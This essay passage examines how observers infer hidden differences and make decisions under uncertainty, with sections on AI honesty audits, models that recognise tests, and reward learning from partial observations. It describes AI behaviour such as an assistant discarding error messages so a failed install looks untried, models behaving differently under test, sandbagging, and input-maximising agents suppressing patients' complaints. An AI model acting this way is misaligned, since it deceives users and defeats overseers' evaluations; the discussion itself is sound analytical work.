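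Further observations can narrow the possibilities. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays once it is let out. If it keeps whining when its owner plainly does not believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If it gives up, it may be responding to what the owner thinks. Researchers can vary a model's circumstances in the same way, but a new prompt may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a role. When Gemini was told that it was a secret service agent, it wrote its answers like a scene from a novel and stopped playing the role when asked. When a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false answers may not have been lies.

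Researchers can try to avoid the problem by implanting a belief through fine-tuning. They still have to check that the model has acquired it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Sometimes the model does not acquire the belief, especially if it is implausible. If two copies with different training once answered a question differently, that is therefore good evidence that they differed in their beliefs, their goals or some learned reflex. To find out which, an observer needs to know how each copy would have answered in other circumstances.

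### Honest answers and expected answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will report its beliefs honestly, so developers cannot rely on these methods to remove this uncertainty. The paper counts an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's beliefs.

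One example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. The engineers label all the code in the training set correctly, but they would miss some subtle faults in other code. One possible model reports what it believes about the code, and another predicts what the engineers would say. Both give the same answers on the training set and earn the same rewards. A training method that selects only for performance on that set may therefore produce either model.

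A second theorem covers engineers who also make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and the model is capable enough to earn the highest reward in all circumstances, it will always be the kind that predicts the engineers. Honest answers would earn it less reward whenever the engineers were wrong.

The first theorem shows that the dishonest model may result, but not how probable this is. It applies when training uses feedback on the model's behaviour alone and the examiners would make a mistake in at least one situation outside the training set. Friedl and colleagues also assume that developers and model divide the world into the same variables, and that the model's capabilities are ideal in its training circumstances. The theorem would not apply to a training method that favoured honest models for some other reason, perhaps because they were simpler.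 It might also not apply to training that used feedback from tools that read the model's beliefs directly, although the audits suggest that such tools are not yet dependable. Developers can also expand what they can check, as astronomers did in 1846 when they saw Neptune through a telescope after inferring its existence from the orbit of Uranus.

The honest model and the model that predicts the engineers' judgements are not behaviourally equivalent, because they give different answers about code with a subtle fault. But engineers who missed the fault and graded the models one at a time would mark the honest answer wrong. They would do better to compare both models' answers about the same code. They would then see that the models disagreed, even if they did not know which was right.

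### Tests that a model can recognise

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour may be limited to tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a well-known test of honesty looked like ones they would encounter in real use. Most of the models, especially the larger and newer ones, judged them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. Asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking about the prompts may have drawn attention to their artificiality, and a model that recognises a test need not behave differently because of it. However, Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that some leading models behave differently when tested.

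In the earlier calculation, each of ten tests had a 0.1 chance of exposing a surviving difference, and ten agreements lowered the probability of a difference from 0.39 to 0.18. Suppose one system is a model that recognises nine tests in ten and then behaves as the examiners would like. Each test's chance of exposing the difference drops to 0.01, and the same ten agreements lower the probability only to 0.37. In that case, an old record from real use, where nothing suggested a test, can be better evidence than a new set of tests that both models pass.

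Even a full record of what a model did may leave its motive unclear. Suppose an AI agent opens a forbidden file during a test. It may have wanted to steal the answers, or only to learn how the test was scored. Either motive could have led to the same actions, so the agent's written reasoning is important evidence. Smith and colleagues consider reasoning that states an intention to deceive a sound basis for judging current models. But they warn that written reasoning does not always reflect what determines a model's actions, and that more capable models may learn to leave their real plans out of it.

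## Whether an AI that ignores unobserved differences acts wrongly

An AI can also be the observer. Suppose a program controls the pain relief for the two patients. It has the nurse's note that one of them flinched, and both now lie still under a muscle relaxant. Whether it is a mistake for the program to treat them exactly alike depends on why it does so and what is at stake for the patients.

### Three ways to ignore a difference

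The program's model of a patient may include only the current monitor readings, with no variable for pain or for what happened an hour ago. It would then treat two patients with the same readings identically, and the nurse's note could not affect its calculations.

A second program has the variable, and its model allows for pain without movement, but it gives that possibility a prior probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

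A third AI gives the unobserved difference *no value*. It may estimate the chance that a paralysed patient is in pain as well as a careful anaesthetist would and still do nothing. Its goal covers only its own inputs, such as alarms and complaints, and the patient causes neither.

All three programs leave the patient without relief, so their behaviour does not show which fault each has. It might show this if the nurse had fitted a cuff before giving the relaxant, so that the patient could squeeze a hand to signal pain. The first program would register only a moving hand. The second would have to attribute the squeeze to something other than pain. The third would correctly predict another squeeze, but would still give no relief unless its designers had counted squeezes as complaints.

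### A decision about pain relief

The invented numbers used earlier to illustrate persistence gave a probability of 0.39 that the two patients still differ. This example uses the same figure as the probability that the patient who flinched still feels pain. It assumes that relief does 1 unit of harm, including side effects and slower waking, and that untreated pain does 10.

| | Pain (0.39) | No pain (0.61) | Average cost |
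|---|---|---|---|
| Give relief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 3.9 |

Doing nothing costs ten times the probability of pain, so relief is the better choice whenever that probability is above 0.1.

A decision can be wrong in its outcome or wrong given the evidence. In 61 of 100 such cases the patient feels nothing, and a program that withholds relief has the better outcome. Over all 100 cases that program does much worse, with a total loss of 390 against 100 for one that gives relief. When the patient feels nothing, giving relief is wrong only in outcome, and withholding it is wrong only given the evidence. Designers who judged programs by single outcomes would prefer the worse program most of the time.

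The program that assigns zero probability to pain is wrong given the evidence. The program without a variable for pain has made no error in its calculations, and the fault lies with designers who could have foreseen that the notes would matter. The program whose goal depends only on its inputs may have chosen the best action for that goal. Calling its choice wrong requires a moral premise that probability theory does not provide, namely that the patient's pain matters whether or not the program observes it.

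For real patients, 0.39 is far too high. The British audit's figures, with a generous allowance for the flinch, gave roughly 1 chance in 13,600 that a patient who flinched was conscious. The loss from doing nothing would then be less than 0.001 on average, so with the losses assumed here, relief for conscious pain would not be worth giving. A program that withheld relief for this reason would have taken the record into account and found it too weak, but an observer at the bedside could not tell this from neglect.

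### When ignoring costs nothing

A record matters to a decision only if it could change what the program does. Without the nurse's note, the probability that the patients differ is 0.12 on the earlier numbers. Either could be the one in pain, so the chance for each is 0.06. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 0.6 per patient, which is less than the loss from giving relief, so the program should leave both alone. The note raises the expected loss from not treating the patient who flinched to 3.9, so the program should treat that patient. If the loss from relief were 0.2, the program should treat that patient with or without the note, and if it were 5, it should not treat in either case. For this patient, ignoring the note does harm only if the loss from relief is between 0.6 and 3.9.

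Ignoring a difference is also harmless if no evidence supports it. Once the input x has put two copies of the five-state machine in the same state, a program that treats them alike loses nothing, however differently they behaved before. The same applies to a supposed hidden feature of the kind Yudkowsky calls an additional invisible. If neither a record nor a tested law suggests which patient has it, there is no reason to treat the patients differently.

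*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that, in practice, programs without memory can do reasonably well in many environments that they can see only in part. However, finding the best such program is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

### Acting without memory

In other environments the loss has no limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove this with a small example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. A machine has two buttons and two states that look the same. In each state, one button gives a reward of R and moves the machine to the other state, while the other button gives a penalty of R and leaves the state unchanged. The buttons swap roles between the two states.

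An agent that could see the state would win R at every step. An agent with a fixed response to each observation always presses the same button, because it only ever gets one observation. At best it wins R once and then loses R at every later step. R can be as large as we like, so there is no limit to how much worse an agent can do by confusing just two states.

Pressing buttons at random gives an average of zero. Pressing them alternately is far better, because the agent then loses at most once and wins at every later step. The agent still cannot see the state, but it makes up for this by remembering only which button comes next.

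Another of their examples is closer to the case of the two patients. Two corridors lead to two rooms that look identical. The agent receives a reward of 2 at the next step after reaching the first room, and nothing after reaching the second. A standard learning method, TD(0), estimates the value of each observation from the reward and the observation that immediately follow it. Both corridors lead to what looks like the same room, with no reward on the way, so TD(0) gives them equal values. If the agent uses both equally often and later rewards count in full, that value is 1, although the true values are 2 and 0. Singh and colleagues note that a method that averages the total reward of whole paths gets the values right. The agent saw which corridor it took, but TD(0) does not use that information once the agent is in the room.

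A more thorough solution is for the program to keep a "belief", a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every observation. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out that two histories may end in the same observation but justify different beliefs, and so different reward estimates. A reward model that uses only the latest observation cannot represent this difference. But the program has to update its beliefs with a learned model of how the hidden state changes, and that model will be partly wrong, so errors may build up with each update.

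They prove that, for one class of models, the average error stays within a fixed limit if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P is the least overlap between what may happen next from any two states, so it is high in a system where the effect of the starting state fades quickly. κ_Φ is the least overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If κ_Φ is 0.5, the condition requires κ_P to be above 0.6. A difference that has a 0.9 chance of surviving each period gives a κ_P of only about 0.1, and the condition then fails unless the observations carry almost no information about the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the program's beliefs may be accurate even when it fails. But the guarantee mostly covers systems where the effects of past states fade quickly, and old records are least useful in those systems.

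### Preferences that behaviour leaves open

To help a patient, a program must also know what the patient wants, and behaviour alone may not reveal this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which scores how much they want each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns these wants into behaviour with whatever biases the person has. The paper assumes that an AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

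Someone who always eats cake may want cake and be good at getting what they want. They may also want to avoid cake and be perfectly bad at it, or want nothing and simply behave this way. Suppose p is a planner that turns a reward function R into behaviour, and −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour as p combined with R. The likelihood ratio between these accounts is 1 however much behaviour the AI observes, so its observations give it no reason to favour one over another.

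Scientists usually exclude far-fetched accounts by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The account on which the person wants nothing is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They argue informally, without proof, that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases needs much more detail, for instance about why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All their results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

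People nevertheless judge each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. One might be that somebody who screams during an injection wants it to stop. A program without this assumption can study screams indefinitely and find no evidence that anyone wants the injection to stop. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the program of neglecting evidence, because the screams count as evidence only under assumptions that its designers left out.

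### Training on what evaluators can see

Many reward models learn from people who compare examples of a model's behaviour and choose the better one. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when these people see only part of what the model did.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and the user reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, just as if the assistant had never tried to install the program. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0 (I invented the numbers, but the structure is theirs). A user who thinks that a blank log hides a failure with probability h will value it at −6h. If h is one half, that is −3, which looks better than the −5 for a visible failure. Hiding errors earns a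 higher score whenever h is below 5/6, although the user would always prefer to see them.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the evaluators would rate one policy highest, but a different policy is actually best. Compared with the second policy, the first must do at least one of two things. It may make the evaluators overestimate its results more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real value to stop them from underestimating its results, which the paper calls overjustification. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it prints a long log nobody wants just to prove that an installation worked. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

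A program can come to place no value on a difference because its evaluators cannot see it. They may care a lot whether an installation failed, but if two outcomes look the same to them, the program cannot learn from their feedback to prefer one to the other.

One remedy is to model what the evaluators believed when they gave their feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall a simulated robot hand that evaluators praised when it hovered in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. Developers who know what the evaluators thought they saw can credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

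The method treats a person's judgement as a sum over features, each with its own weight. Suppose an evaluator gives 3 to a run in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and 2 to a run in which she believes it also scratched the table. A scratch must then have a weight of −1. If nothing she sees leads her to believe in a scratch, no amount of feedback will reveal its weight. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluators come to believe in from what they see.

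In very small experiments covering four test cases, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training that modelled the evaluator's beliefs, based on what the evaluator could see, did so in three cases, though they attributed one of these to luck. *RLHS* (2025) instead has evaluators judge an interaction after a simulation of its consequences, which should help with differences that show up later but cannot help with any that never do.

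### Agents that value only their inputs

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. It weighs every computable explanation of its inputs, predicts what inputs would follow each action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is itself one of its inputs. A commenter on an essay by Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI, remarks that AIXI "only knows about perceptions". That is a little unfair, since some of the explanations it weighs may describe a whole world, but AIXI cares about things in such a world only if they affect the reward it receives.

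Suppose the program in the operating theatre is like this, and its only relevant input is a complaint after surgery, which carries a penalty of 10. If nine in ten patients forget their pain, as in an earlier example, the average penalty for untreated pain is 0.39 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.39. This is less than the penalty for giving relief, so the program withholds it. The program would also give a drug that prevented the remaining memories, if it could do so for a penalty of 0.1. It could make both choices even if all its probabilities were accurate.

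One of the commenters on *This Territory Does Not Exist* states this worry in general terms. An agent that tries to minimise the errors it observes can succeed by distorting its observations, like someone who relies on a thermometer that shows 22 degrees when it is really 24. The verificationist who wrote the post replies that "bias" can simply mean disagreement with other thermometers. The commenter points out that most instruments may share the same bias. The verificationist accepts that if every thermometer had always been one degree off, there would be no bias, only a different scale. This is tolerable for temperature, but the same reasoning about pain would imply that if a drug removed every sign and memory of pain, there would be no pain left to relieve.

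A program that values things outside itself has to connect them with its inputs. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, discusses beliefs that make this connection, such as a belief about which physical states go with the input that an agent calls "green". He doubts that an AI could manage with physics alone, even if it fully understood physics and is itself a physical thing. An agent needs a model of the world to have expectations and inputs to learn, and if nothing linked the two, it would collect data and never use it.

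He allows for one possible exception, updateless decision theory, in which the agent does not use hypotheses that it revises as evidence comes in, but he says he does not understand the theory well enough to judge. He also warns that if the agent is to prefer simple explanations, designers might penalise bridge hypotheses too much or too little for their complexity, compared with physical ones. One commenter proposes building the links into an innate model instead of treating them as separate hypotheses. These issues are part of a larger problem, which Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, describes as designing a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world it reasons about. AIXI is the standard contrast, because it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment.

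In the discussion under his essay, Bensinger notes that an agent can also have bridge hypotheses about someone else's experience. The program in the operating theatre needs one that links the state of a patient's nerves to pain. It never receives the patient's pain as an input, but that alone is no reason to reject the hypothesis. An agent that can be switched off also needs a belief about which physical states would end its inputs, and it can't correct that belief after they end.

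### The ship that never reports back

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth sending a ship to found a colony in a very distant cluster of galaxies. By the time the ship arrived, the expansion of the universe would prevent any message from coming back. The effort would be purely for the sake of the people who would live there.

Suppose a ship would carry colonists so far away that no news of them could return. An agent that values only its inputs would consider only the expense of the launch. Someone who cares about the colonists, and accepts physical laws that imply the ship continues to exist, has nearly as much reason to launch it as if the colonists could write home. That reason depends on how likely the ship is to arrive and how good the colonists' lives would be, which are the same whether or not news can travel back.

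*This Territory Does Not Exist* treats this as a tough question and admits that altruism is "complicated to ground" if the existence of other people is meaningless. In defence, it argues that helping a neighbour raises the same difficulty, because under verificationism it is equally incoherent to ask whether the neighbour has experiences. It adds that rejecting verificationism would not produce a great argument for altruism either.

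The first point widens the problem. One commenter, who otherwise largely agrees with the post, answers the second by saying that if other people have experiences, they would simply prefer those experiences to be pleasant. Someone can hold this preference without arguing that everyone should share it, but it depends on other people's experiences being real. Pressed further, the author calls the altruistic preference incoherent. Another commenter objects that strict verificationism would also rule out selfish plans, since it makes talk of one's future self meaningless. The author replies that claims about future experiences do make sense. This may be enough to defend selfish plans, but it does not give anyone a reason to launch the ship.

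Much ordinary kindness resembles the launch. People leave money to a hospital in their wills, or pay to vaccinate children they will never hear about. They have to care about these people and also believe they exist, on evidence that falls well short of seeing the result. Distance can still be a good reason to do less, because we often know less about what would help people far away. That makes our help less likely to work, but it doesn't mean the people matter less.

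### People judged by their record

So far the program's mistake has been to ignore a real difference. It may also act on a difference that does not exist, and the person affected may have good reason to object.

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder begin their essay *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) with someone who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a guest spills wine on this person's sleeve. At home, their spouse smells it and concludes that they have been drinking again. Basu and Schroeder argue that the spouse has wronged this person by believing this, even if the spouse never says so. They call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief.

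The spouse has some evidence. Suppose the record suggests a 5 per cent chance of a relapse at any one party, the smell is certain after a relapse, and a spill or something like it would cause the smell 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The probability of a relapse is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51.

Near-even odds are far too little evidence for a settled belief. Basu and Schroeder also think that the moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. Critics answer that only evidence can justify a belief, while the stakes affect what we should do about it. They suspect that the wrong in such stories is careless reasoning or how the believer then behaves. Both sides can agree that the spouse should not have concluded anything from near-even odds. They disagree about cases where the evidence is strong but the belief is false, because the critics see these as only bad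 luck.

False attributions also do measurable harm. Using invented CVs, Kroft and colleagues showed that a gap in employment can reduce an applicant's chance of being invited to interview, even when the gap isn't evidence of anything about the applicant. In the sandbagging game, the auditors accused all three harmless models.

The shell factory records show how much such harms can change a decision. A woman who has had one accident is about 75 per cent likely to be more liable to accidents than a colleague who has had none. But on Greenwood and Yule's formula, she can expect only 0.33 more accidents than her colleague over the next five weeks. If an accident does 10 units of harm and moving her from her bench does 5, moving her would prevent 3.3 units and cause 5. A woman who has had three accidents can expect 0.98 more than the same colleague, so moving her would prevent 9.8 units, more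 than the 5 it would cause. The observer therefore has to consider how large the difference is likely to be, as well as how likely it is to exist.

### A rule on evidence and stakes

Both worries suggest the same rule. Act on a supposed difference if

p × M > c + (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability of the difference given the whole record, M is the harm that acting prevents if the difference is real, c is the cost of the act in any case, and F is the further harm to someone wrongly judged. A patient who receives unnecessary relief suffers no insult, so F is 0, and 0.39 × 10 exceeds 1. For an accusation of drinking, let c be 0, M be 4 and F be 10. The left side is then about 2 and the right side about 4.9, so the spouse should not make it.

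The rule covers neglect and false attribution when they cause harm, but it does not settle whether a belief can wrong someone when nobody acts on it. Part of the answer may be that assigning a probability to something falls short of believing it. A program that assigns a probability of 0.39 to the patient being in pain does not believe that the patient is in pain, but it can still provide relief. Whether assigning a high probability could itself wrong someone is a separate dispute.

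Adding up harms can also be unfair. Many small benefits to others may outweigh a serious harm to one person, and the same few people with bad records may suffer most of the mistakes. The rule can count these harms, but it does not specify who should bear them. Designers who care about fairness need further limits, such as letting old records lapse or letting people dispute them.

Enormous stakes cause a different problem. Yudkowsky imagines undetectable demons who will torture an unimaginably large number of people if anyone says the word "Niblick". The rule seems to forbid the word, however improbable the demons are. He concedes that such cases break his own principle in theory. One reply is that no evidence favours demons who punish the word over demons who punish silence, so the two threats cancel. But this requires the two to be equally probable, and with stakes this high the slightest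 difference would determine what the rule requires. The rule is therefore safest where experience limits both the probabilities and the stakes, as it does in an operating theatre.

Comparing expected losses also shows when to look for more evidence before acting. Suppose the nurse did fit a cuff, and asking the patient to squeeze if in pain carries a loss of 0.2. If every patient in pain would squeeze and no other patient would, asking first and treating those who squeeze has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.39 × 1, or 0.59, which is better than the loss of 1 from treating at once. Asking first is still better if only some patients in pain would squeeze, as long as at least about 89 per cent of them would. The spouse can test more easily, by asking what happened at the party. This also answers part of Basu and Schroeder's complaint, because it gives the person a chance to explain the wine before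 anyone draws a conclusion from their past.
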